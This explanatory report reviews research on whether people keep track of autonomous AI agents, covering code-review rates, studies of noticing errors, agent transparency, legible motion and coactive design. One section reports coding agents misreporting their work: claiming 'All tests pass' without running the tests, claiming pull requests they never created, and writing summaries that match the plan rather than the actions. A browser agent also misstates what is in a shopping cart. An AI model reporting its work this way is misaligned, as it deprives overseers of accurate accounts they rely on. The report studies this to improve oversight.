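The drop in human review seems to come more from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews than from reviewers ignoring AI's work in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so some of the missing reviews may not have mattered, though this measure leaves out faults that nobody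 has noticed yet.

AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval, which could mean that people read them more carefully or that the changes waited in a longer queue.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it came from a small number of very active people.

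For people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. The same group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are. The fall may also show that people can't keep up with many agents at once. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

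### Do people notice what the agent has done?

Experiments can answer this more directly, because the researchers know what the agent did and can check whether people noticed.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

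Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers. This probably lowered the overall figure but doesn't easily explain why testers got worse as the session went on.

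The result matters because an agent that must ask before every command has very little self-directedness. But approving a command takes much less thought than choosing one, and a person can approve it without reading it. So requiring approval limits an agent's autonomy without necessarily giving its user the knowledge that players of the blocks game got from giving orders. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, although most of those commands are probably safe.

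*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood the code an agent had written. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. The instructions warned people that the checks covered only basic functions.

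People fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. In one task, a program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero.

People went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they run a test or do something similar that produced evidence of the error. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. The code was available to them throughout, so the agent didn't cause them to miss the errors by withholding information.

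People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the hidden error. After each task, they rated how sure they were that the code met the requirements, and they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix the error. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden error but not the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right.

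This gives some support to the rankings in the blocks game, where each player also compared only their own experiences. The support is limited because someone who has just found an error has an obvious reason to feel thorough.

The experiment tested how well people understood what the agent produced, which is different from knowing what the agent did. A person may know which function the agent wrote and still miss a flaw in it.

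A smaller study comes closer to measuring whether people know what an agent has done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people run a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at it gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's pass and estimated it. Three of the six users didn't notice that it had guessed, although they could look at its steps and screenshots.

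None of these studies varies how much an agent decides for itself and then measures how well people know what it is doing. The experiments show that people miss important things about what agents do and produce, but they don't show that people would miss fewer if the agents were less autonomous. The records of approvals and reviews show people handing over more work to agents, but they don't measure how aware people are of what the agents do.

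### Are these agents easier to inspect than an autopilot?

Coding agents should in some ways be easier to keep track of than earlier automated systems. A developer can ask a coding agent in plain English why it is doing something, whereas the crew of the China Airlines 747 couldn't ask the autopilot why it was turning the controls further and further to one side. The agent also leaves a lasting log, so someone who stops watching for an hour can still find out what happened, while a player who lost track of the agent in the blocks game had no way to look back.

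That may be enough for a developer who has handed over a whole task and will check the code before using it, but it is less likely to be enough when several people or agents are changing the same code at once.

But a log helps only if somebody reads it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Many users of the browser agent found its text and screenshots long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result and investigated further only if something seemed wrong.

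Reading about the agent's steps can also be falsely reassuring. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers that the browser agent had already produced. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. An agent can go to the right website, look up the right people and still copy down the wrong number. In a third study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their judgements meaningfully more accurate.

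The record can also be inaccurate. The software that runs an agent's tool calls also logs them, so the log is a good guide to which commands the agent ran. But the model writes the reasoning and the final message, and either can be wrong. When one participant asked the browser agent to order a pizza, its text listed three items added to the shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

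Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with the logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. A second language model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by the number of actions of each type.

These numbers overstate the problem, partly because a useful summary has to leave out most of the log and partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims, so the message could cover at most about 7 per cent of the actions. If an agent edits 20 files and reports that it has "renamed the function everywhere", the method counts one edit as mentioned and 19 as left out, although the reader has learned about all 20.

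False claims are a more serious problem. In one session, the agent's final message was "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command to create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the rate for all claims could be much lower. Something outside the recorded session might also explain a few of the mismatches.

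They also found that when an agent departed further from its original plan, its final message tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. This measure is coarse, because it sorts everything into six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. But if the finding is right, the message is least reliable when the user most needs it, since a user who has seen the plan and is told nothing different will assume the agent followed it.

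Users have also reported agents that misrepresented what they had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes such cases in its collection of people's accounts of delegated work that went wrong. It can include only the misrepresentations that somebody discovered.

A developer who suspects a false claim about tests can search the log for the command that runs them, but has no equally simple way to check an agent's reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research showing that the reasoning a language model writes down can differ from the process that produced its answer. In the sessions they studied, users often had little reasoning to read. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions contained a separate record of it, and a typical entry was 40 characters long. A log of tool calls can't supply the missing reasoning, so users may still struggle, like Zoë's scientists, to understand why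 an agent did something.

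## What can an agent show people so that they can follow it?

An experiment can test the trade-off fairly directly by varying what an agent discloses while keeping its autonomy fixed. If people follow the agent better when it discloses more, then too little disclosure caused at least part of their loss of awareness. If they don't, the cause may be autonomy itself, or the agent may have disclosed the wrong things.

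What people tell each other is some guide to what an agent should disclose. In the blocks game, all-human teams spent about 60 per cent of their talk on their progress and on where things were. Players volunteered this information, and Johnson and colleagues report that they also asked each other for updates when somebody picked up a block.

A message as short as "I've got red", from either partner, could have prevented much of the duplicated work in treatment 4 of the 2012 experiment.

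The human players talked mainly about things other than the reasons for their choices. They probably didn't need to explain themselves, because everyone knew the goal and searched in much the same way. An agent that plans differently from a person may need to explain its choices more.

### A model of what to disclose

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts what an agent can disclose into three levels. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the model and reviews five early studies of transparency, three of which used it. The examples in the last column of the table below apply the model to the blocks game.

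| Level | What the agent discloses | Example from the blocks game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Going to room 6 to look for red." |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | "It's the nearest room I haven't searched." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "I'll be there in 20 seconds, but it may not have a red block." |

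The levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting), but they concern the agent as well as its surroundings. Chen and colleagues don't claim that people always need all three. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Bhaskara notes that the studies had not tested this.

The model leaves out some of what the human players talked about. A player who mentions two yellow blocks in the corner room is passing on a fact that somebody else may need, not describing their own plans or reasons. The model was designed mainly for people who supervise agents, and they have less use for such facts than a teammate who is also fetching blocks.

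It also says little about what the agent knows of the person. Bhaskara describes an earlier scheme by Joseph Lyons that calls this "robot-of-human" transparency. It includes a shared understanding of who is responsible for which task, and what the robot has noticed about the person's state, such as fatigue. In the blocks game, an agent that announced "I think you're getting blue" would let the player correct it.

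### Does disclosure make people more aware?

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that travelled with a squad of soldiers. The vehicle followed a set path, and only the display differed between the three groups of 15.

The basic display had four icons, which turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the vehicle's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications. A second display added coloured regions to the map for shelling, communications and terrain, with red for hazards and green for advantages. A third added the expected state of each resource at the end of the route and marked the uncertain regions.

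Students answered eight questions 18 times each. When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, they scored 31 per cent with the basic display, 86 per cent with the second and 79 per cent with the third. When asked which type of hazard the vehicle had last gone through, they scored 37, 79 and 81 per cent.

These gains are large but unsurprising, since the basic display didn't show hazards. Boyce and colleagues removed the hazard questions from the main analysis because they thought the comparison was unfair to students who had never had the information. On four questions that everyone could answer, the average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. An overall test showed some difference in the pattern of answers (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons of the displays found no significant differences.

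Opacity is a lack of specific knowledge, and the hazard questions are the ones that test for it. Students who could see the hazards mostly knew why the vehicle was in trouble, while those who couldn't see them mostly didn't, even though the vehicle had the same autonomy in both cases. Leaving out these questions makes sense for testing whether a richer display makes people more alert in general, which it apparently doesn't, but not for measuring opacity.

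Showing expected outcomes and uncertainty made no measurable difference. In a test of six questions, students with the second and third displays did about equally well (p = 0.98). However, none of the eight questions asked what would happen next, so students had no chance to show that they had learned anything from the forecasts.

Bhaskara reports that in a later study of the same vehicle, Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) paused the simulation and asked people about the vehicle's status, its reasoning and the likely results of its actions. People answered the questions about reasoning and results better when the display included predicted outcomes than when it showed only status and reasons. Their answers about current status were equally good with every display.

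Selkowitz and colleagues also tested a fourth display that added uncertainty to the predictions. It did not do significantly better than the simpler ones, and Bhaskara reports no significant difference between the displays with and without uncertainty. The results therefore don't show that adding uncertainty did any harm, although it is possible, as Bhaskara suggests, that too much information overwhelmed people.

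### Do reasons help people catch an agent's mistakes?

Someone who knows why an agent proposes an action should be better able to tell when the agent is wrong. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps a person manage a group of robots.

In the first experiment, 60 people each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group of 20 heard only that the agent recommended a change. Another group also got the reason, such as dense fog. The last group got the reason and the age of the report it came from, such as one hour.

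People who got no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions. Those who got only reasons accepted 1.14, and those who also got the age of the report accepted 2.65. The group with only reasons accepted significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions had received no reasons.

Everyone had enough information to choose the right route without the agent, because the commander's messages said whether a danger was real or had cleared. The agent's reasons didn't reveal which route was right, but knowing that its reason was fog, for example, probably helped people see which message to look for.

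It is less clear why adding the report's age undid much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had predicted that extra information would overwhelm people, but the age was one short item per message, and the people who received it didn't report a higher workload. If anything, they felt less time pressure and frustration than the group given only reasons.

Wright and colleagues also suggest that the age of the report was ambiguous, which seems more likely. An hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true, and the agent didn't say how it interpreted the delay. People who couldn't decide whether the report still held may have deferred to the agent. The researchers didn't ask them how they interpreted the report's age, so this is only a plausible guess.

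The same experiment also measured situation awareness, mostly of the convoy's surroundings. The group that knew the age of the reports scored highest on noticing their surroundings, but caught fewer of the agent's mistakes than the group given only reasons. There was also a trend towards better predictions as the agent disclosed more. Wright and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention to their surroundings because they were neglecting the route decisions. Measuring only general awareness would have made the most detailed messages look best.

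In a second experiment, another 60 people could see possible dangers on both the original and the alternative route. The agent's explanations were longer and included how it had weighed each danger. This time, giving reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions. People who can see both routes may need an agent's reasons less, though the longer messages could also have made the reasons harder to use.

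Showing the agent's uncertainty was more useful in a study by Mercado and colleagues, whose results Bhaskara reports. People chose between two plans for a mission with unmanned vehicles. The agent always recommended plan A, but sometimes plan B was better. When the agent gave only its recommendation, people rejected bad recommendations about 55 per cent of the time. This rose to 67 per cent when they also saw the agent's reasons and 81 per cent when they saw its uncertainty too. They also accepted good recommendations more often, at a rate that rose from about 76 per cent to 87 per cent with reasons and 89 per cent with uncertainty added.

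Extra detail helped people reject bad advice in this study but not in the RoboLeader experiment, possibly because the messages differed in content. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" describes a possible problem with the recommended plan, while "Time of report: 1 hour" leaves people to work out whether anything is wrong. The experiments differ in many other ways, so it would be worth testing both kinds of message in the same task.

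*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, finds an overall trend in favour of transparency. The evidence was most promising where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised the agent. There, situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload, although results varied with the task and with how the display presented the information.

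This is good evidence that disclosure helps, but it comes from agents that waited for a person to decide. RoboLeader and the mission-planning agent only suggested actions, and RoboLeader's simulation paused until the person had answered. The most autonomous agent in the blocks game never waited, so its partner would have needed information early enough to act on it, while busy with something else.

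### When a robot leaves the planned route

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that changed its plan without asking. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter was due to drop supplies. They had seen the route on a map and in a video, and had walked it once in a training mission. On the mission itself, the robot left this route before reaching a bridge because the river had dried up. The river was still out of sight, so people couldn't see why the robot had turned.

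In an experiment by Kox and colleagues, a robot said nothing to half of the participants during a mission. It gave the others regular spoken updates, and at the turn it announced that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. The experimenters paused the mission several times to ask how trustworthy the robot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust fell when the silent robot left the route but stayed steady when the robot explained itself. Immediately after the turn, the difference in trust was 1.2 points. Over the whole mission, trust averaged 5.1 for the talking robot and 4.3 for the silent one. The updates didn't noticeably increase people's workload, and they didn't affect how well people did their other task of counting barrels that might contain bombs.

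This comes closer to the blocks game than the studies of suggestions do, because the robot decided and acted by itself. But Kox and colleagues measured people's trust, not their awareness of where the robot was going or what it would do next. People heard a voice in one condition and silence in the other, so the voice itself may also have affected trust. Kox and colleagues think this is unlikely because the routine updates in the training mission had no effect on trust.

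Trust is a poor substitute for awareness, as one detail of the design shows. For half of the people, the mission failed because the riverbed hadn't fully dried and had turned to quicksand, so the robot's explanation was partly wrong. Failure lowered trust, as it should, but by about the same amount whether or not the robot had given the explanation. The robot that explained itself was therefore still rated higher than the one that didn't, even though it had confidently misled people.

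In the training mission, the routine updates probably had no effect on trust because people already knew the route. Someone who expects to cross the bridge learns nothing new from "Approaching bridge." An agent may therefore be able to leave out most of its updates if it shares its plan at the start and reports any departure from that plan.

This works only if people can interpret the agent's silence. Like the captain's in Norman's Cape Cod case, a robot's silence is ambiguous. It could mean that everything is going to plan, that its radio has failed, or that it hasn't noticed a problem. A brief signal at regular intervals would rule out a dead radio but not an unnoticed problem.

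### What disclosure costs

When an agent discloses more, people have more to read, but the experiments offer little evidence that this increases their workload or slows them down. Mercado, Selkowitz, Wright, Kox and Boyce, each with colleagues, found no significant effect on overall workload. Bhaskara reviews three studies that measured how long people took to decide or move on, and only one experiment among them found that people took longer with more information.

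These results are reassuring, but workload can also stay low because people ignore the messages. Someone who skips every explanation will report the same workload as someone who received none, and will know no more. Wright and colleagues tracked eye movements and found no significant difference in how often or how long people fixed their gaze, but they report totals for the whole mission, which don't show whether people read the reasons.

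The messages in these experiments were also short. In the RoboLeader experiments, either the agent or the commander sent a message about every 30 seconds. If an agent sent 40 words each time, someone who reads 240 words a minute would spend 10 of every 30 seconds reading them. Three such agents would take up all of that person's time. An experiment with one agent and a few words per message can't show that disclosure would still take little time with many agents.

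Kox and colleagues point out that someone who had to keep track of everything a robot did would gain nothing by delegating to it. The definition of opacity allows for this, since an agent counts as opaque only when people lack sufficient awareness of it.

Disclosure could also make people complacent, because an agent that explains itself fluently may seem competent, and people may then check it less. The evidence is mixed. People in the mission-planning study rejected more bad advice as the agent disclosed more, but in the first RoboLeader experiment, extra detail seemed to make people more accepting of the agent's advice.

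In that experiment, the group that caught the most mistakes also trusted the agent least. Its average trust score was 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group that got no reasons and 61.6 for the group that got both reasons and the age of the report. Only the difference between the two groups that got reasons (54.4 and 61.6) was significant. The group that caught the most mistakes also rated the agent as less usable than either of the other groups did. A designer who chose a display based on these ratings would have rejected the one that helped people most.

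The experiments mostly avoid the last drawback, because their participants had trained on the display and the researchers repeatedly asked them about it or made them respond to it. RoboLeader's operators, for example, had to click a button to acknowledge each suggestion before they could answer it. Ordinary users can close the window, and many users of the browser agent looked mainly at the final result. These studies therefore show how much people can learn from an agent that discloses more, which may be much more than they usually learn.

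### Movement that reveals a goal

A robot can also show people what it is doing by the way it moves, so they don't have to read anything. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches straight for the one on the right. At first, an onlooker can't tell which cup it is reaching for. If the arm instead swings out to the right, the onlooker will guess its goal sooner.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, explain why these two movements serve different purposes. A predictable movement is the one an observer who knows the goal would expect. A legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and correctly. The straight reach is more predictable, and the swing is more legible.

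Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to some goal, the observer concludes that the robot is probably going somewhere else. When the cost of a path is simply its length, the probability of a goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−E)

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved. E is the extra distance the robot will have travelled if G is its goal. It equals the distance already covered plus the distance left to G, minus the direct distance from the start to G. The symbol ∝ means we work out the right-hand side for every goal, then divide each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

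Suppose two equally likely goals are each 10 units from the start, and the robot travels 4 units straight towards the one on the right. It is now 6 units from the right goal and 7 from the left. Its extra distance is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 if it is heading right and 4 + 7 − 10 = 1 if it is heading left. The goals therefore have weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the probability of the right goal is 1/1.37, or about 0.73.

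Now suppose it swings away from the left goal during those 4 units and ends up 6.5 units from the right goal and 8.4 from the left. The extra distances are 0.5 and 2.4. Exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and exp(−2.4) is about 0.09, so the probability of the right goal is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.09), or 0.87. The third row of the table is for a wider swing, at 45 degrees to the direct line.

| First 4 units of the path | Distance left to right goal | Distance left to left goal | Probability of right goal | Extra travel |
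|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right goal | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Swung away from the left goal | 6.5 | 8.4 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Swung further | 7.7 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.7 |

The first half unit of extra travel raises the probability by 14 percentage points, but the next 1.2 units raise it by only 4. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the goal. After 4 units, 0.84 bits remain with the straight path and 0.56 with the moderate swing.

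Dragan and colleagues score a movement by averaging this probability over time, giving more weight to the early part. A robot that reveals its goal in the first second therefore scores better than one that reveals it just before arriving.

The formula depends on an assumption about how strongly people react to detours. If they reacted twice as strongly, E would count double, and the probabilities for the first two paths would be 0.88 and 0.98. The straight path would then be clear enough for most purposes. A designer would have to estimate the strength of people's reactions from real observers.

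The formula also assumes that the observer knows all the possible goals. In the example, the robot must be going either left or right, so a wide swing to the right always counts as evidence for the goal on the right. A real person might decide that the robot was heading for something else or had broken down. In a follow-up paper, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the robot may stray from the movement people expect.

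Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of a moving dot, a robot arm and a person reaching for an object. Viewers stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal. Overall, they could tell the goal sooner from the movements designed to be legible, but those movements matched their expectations less well. This supports the distinction between legible and predictable movement, though someone watching a video to guess a goal pays more attention than a busy teammate would.

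Legible movement is most useful when the robot has chosen its own goal. A person who has just told a robot to fetch the cup on the right gains nothing from the detour. When the robot chooses, the detour gives people some of the knowledge they would have had from giving the order. Saying "right cup" would do this more completely and without the extra travel, but movement also works for bystanders, in noisy places and for people who don't share a language with the robot. It doesn't help people who can't see the robot, as in the blocks game.

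### Plans that people expect

An agent's movement reveals one goal at a time. During a longer task, a person may know the goal but not understand the agent's steps. To avoid this, an agent that uses explicable planning chooses a plan that makes sense to the people watching, even if it isn't the most efficient.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had people label each action in a robot's plans with the part of the task it seemed to serve. An action they couldn't label was one they didn't understand. A program learned to predict these labels, and the planner then balanced each plan's efficiency against how much of it people were likely to understand.

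This could help with the clever agent that confuses its partner by skipping the nearest room in the blocks game. Suppose the route the partner expects takes 100 seconds and the clever route takes 90, but the partner then wastes 15 seconds on a wrong guess. If we simply add these times, the clever route takes 105 seconds, so the expected route is better.

The agent could instead take the clever route and explain it. If the partner needs 3 seconds to read the message and then guesses correctly, the total is 93 seconds, less than either alternative takes. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent shouldn't always do what people expect, because changing their expectations often takes less time.

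Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They assume that a plan looks strange because the person's picture of the task differs from the agent's. The agent searches for the smallest set of differences the person would need to know about to see its plan as the best one, and explains only those.

Kox and colleagues' robot did something similar when it left the planned route. People thought the river was full, but the robot believed it was dry. That one fact made the turn reasonable, so the robot didn't need to describe its route-finding method. People would also have understood the robot without an explanation if it had used the bridge, but it would have given up the shortcut that its freedom to choose was meant to allow.

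Both methods require the agent to estimate what the person believes. If the agent wrongly assumes that its partner knows about the river, it will leave out the one fact its partner needs. It will also fail if its own beliefs are wrong, as in the mission that ended in quicksand.

### What carries over to software agents

A coding agent can signal its approach through the order of its steps. Suppose a developer asks it to fix the checkout page, and it could either correct the refund calculation or replace the whole payment library. Reading the main payment file first would fit either approach, but running the refund tests first would let the developer guess which one it has chosen before it changes anything. When the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, this kind of legibility takes almost no extra work.

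The formula is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a robot arm. Length is a natural measure of an arm's path, and most people have a good sense of what a direct path looks like. Few people know how many files an agent should open to fix a bug, so a detour is harder to recognise. There are also many more than two possible goals. The developer also has to see the steps as they happen, and someone who has left the agent running for an hour does not see them.

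Explicable planning may be more useful here. A coding agent can put a fix where the developers would look for it, follow the project's usual structure and leave unrelated files alone. A different solution might run slightly faster, but the developers would have to work out why it was there each time they came across it.

When the agent has a good reason to depart from what the developer expects, it can say so before it acts. For example, it could write, "The refund code is correct, but the tax table is out of date, so I'm going to change that instead." The developer then knows why the plan changed and what the agent will do next. A general account of how the agent investigates faults would take longer to read and wouldn't identify the file that is about to change.

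## How can the work be arranged so that people keep track?

Even when an agent announces what it is about to do, its partner has to fit their own work around it. Teams can make this easier by settling who decides what, when the agent has to stop, and who can overrule whom.

Coactive design is a method for settling such questions. Johnson and colleagues start with interdependence, meaning what the people and machines doing a job need, or could use, from each other. They then design the machine's abilities to suit. Engineers often start instead with the tasks a machine could do alone and hand them over to it.

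They sort these needs into three requirements. Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of an agent's status and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means that others can rely on the agent's actions when planning their own. Directability means that others can influence what the agent does, through commands or milder means such as suggestions and warnings.

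All three apply in both directions. An agent also has to pick up what people signal, take their likely actions into account, and be able to influence them, for instance by asking for help.

Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A player in the blocks game needs to know which colour the agent is fetching, but not every doorway it passes.

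### From a list of tasks to a list of requirements

The designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out what is sufficient. The first columns break the job into tasks and subtasks. Beside each subtask, the designer lists the capacities it requires, such as information, skills, decisions or physical strength.

The remaining columns set out different ways to share the work. Each alternative has one performer, who does the subtask, and one or more supporters, who might help. The designer then gives each of them one of four colours as a rating, and the colours mean different things depending on the role.

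| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to help, because the performer can't manage alone |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

If the performer is green and the supporter is red, the performer can work alone. Most other combinations suggest a relationship the designer may want to support. For each one, the designer asks who needs to see what, who needs to predict what, and who needs to be able to direct whom.

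Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over one, and a person could help with that. For the help to work, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask before driving on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld device that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

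### Choosing a colour in the blocks game

In treatment 4 of the 2012 experiment, the agent chose which colour to fetch and sometimes chose the one its partner was already carrying. The table below analyses that choice. The ratings are illustrative and assume that the agent can see which colours the team has delivered.

| What the choice requires | Agent (performer) | Person (supporter) |
|---|---|---|
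| Knowing which colours are still due | Green | Red |
| Knowing which colour the person is after | Red | Orange |
| Finding a block of the chosen colour | Green | Green |

The third row describes optional help. The agent can search every room by itself, but the person could save it a trip by mentioning that a room is empty. The second row describes the source of the duplicated work. The agent can't see the person, so it can learn the person's colour only if the person tells it. The same applies to the person, who can't see the agent either.

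Either player could solve this by saying "I'm getting red" when they decide to look for a red block. If they waited until they had picked one up, it would be too late to save the other player the search. The players would need to send one short message per block and have a rule for who gives way if both announce the same colour at once.

The players could also agree before the game that the agent will fetch the first, third and fifth colours and the person will fetch the rest. They then wouldn't need to mention colours, but the arrangement is rigid. A person standing next to a red block would have to leave it for the agent, and could end up waiting with a blue one while the agent searched.

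An agent's predictability prevents duplicated work only if its partner uses the prediction. If both players sensibly go for the next colour due, they will choose the same colour every time. A person who knows that the agent always does this can go for the following colour instead.

The third remedy is to let the person give the agent commands, such as "leave red to me" or "get blue". Players in treatment 3 directed the agent this way, but they had to think about its next job as well as their own. Treatment 4 was meant to remove that burden. Making the command optional would reduce the burden, but the person would have no reason to use it unless they knew what the agent had chosen.

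For this game, the best arrangement is probably for the agent to announce each colour and for the person to object only when there is a clash.

### The DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and some of the same colleagues used coactive design in this 2013 competition, as part of a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks:

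- walking through mud, over hills and through debris
- picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve
- getting into a car, driving it along a road and getting out

Teams did each task five times, with variations they didn't know about in advance. Signals took at least half a second to travel, and the rankings took account of how much data each team used. DARPA intended this to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC's team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved.

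Johnson and colleagues report that IHMC came first with 52 points out of 60. The next two teams scored 39 and 34.

The analysis table helped the team decide what to automate. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so it had to walk reliably by itself. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't write software to do that. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the picture to show the robot where the real one was.

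The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. The team then made the playback pause before each step and display the next movement. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

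The team used 50 of these recordings in the five hose runs, and half ran without any intervention. In each run, the operator paused the robot an average of nine times to check on it and made seven corrections. Eight recordings failed, and the team recovered each time.

It was also hard to tell in advance which controls would be sufficient. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1 per cent by controlling individual joints. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without the joint controls, which a designer might have removed because they were so rarely used.

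The competition can't show how much of IHMC's lead came from coactive design, because the teams also differed in their programmers, their operators and the quality of their walking software, and IHMC put a lot of effort into its walking software. No second IHMC team competed without the method, and other teams may have thought just as carefully about their operators without calling it coactive design. The account also comes from the people who invented the method.

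The scores measure how many tasks were completed, not how well the operator knew what the robot was doing. The operator also had no other job, unlike a player in the blocks game. The history of the hose recordings is more informative because the team and the robot stayed the same while the controls changed. That evidence would be stronger if operators had used all three versions and somebody had counted the failures with each.

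### Changing the agent's autonomy during the work

With adjustable autonomy, either the person or the agent can change how much the agent decides for itself while the work is going on. This could provide the benefits of both high and low autonomy, but Johnson and colleagues warn that it is hard to know what to change and when, because the effect on the whole team is difficult to predict.

The office experiment by Salikutluk and colleagues included an agent that adapted its autonomy to the situation. It fetched a label if it was confident which colour the person needed, and otherwise asked. When a delivery arrived, it could answer the door itself or ask the person to do it.

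| Agent's autonomy | Average team score | Messages per eight-minute round | Messages people answered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 0 | – |
| Low | 197 | 73 | 27% |
| Moderate | 203 | 38 | 66% |
| High | 211 | 5 | 16% |
| Adaptive | 220 | 21 | 42% |

The adaptive agent's lead of 9 points over the highly autonomous one is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment would need around 250 people per group, not ten, to detect a difference of that size reliably.

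Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with both the adaptive agent and the agent with fixed high autonomy than with the agents that had no, low or moderate autonomy. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the agent answer the door rather than from changing its level of autonomy.

An agent with less freedom isn't necessarily easier to work with. The low-autonomy agent asked what to do roughly every seven seconds, and people ignored nearly three-quarters of its questions. Some said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own part of the work.

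In Salikutluk and colleagues' study, people who watched replays rated the adaptive agent's communication 4.0 out of 5 on average, about the same as the highly autonomous agent's, but the researchers didn't measure awareness.

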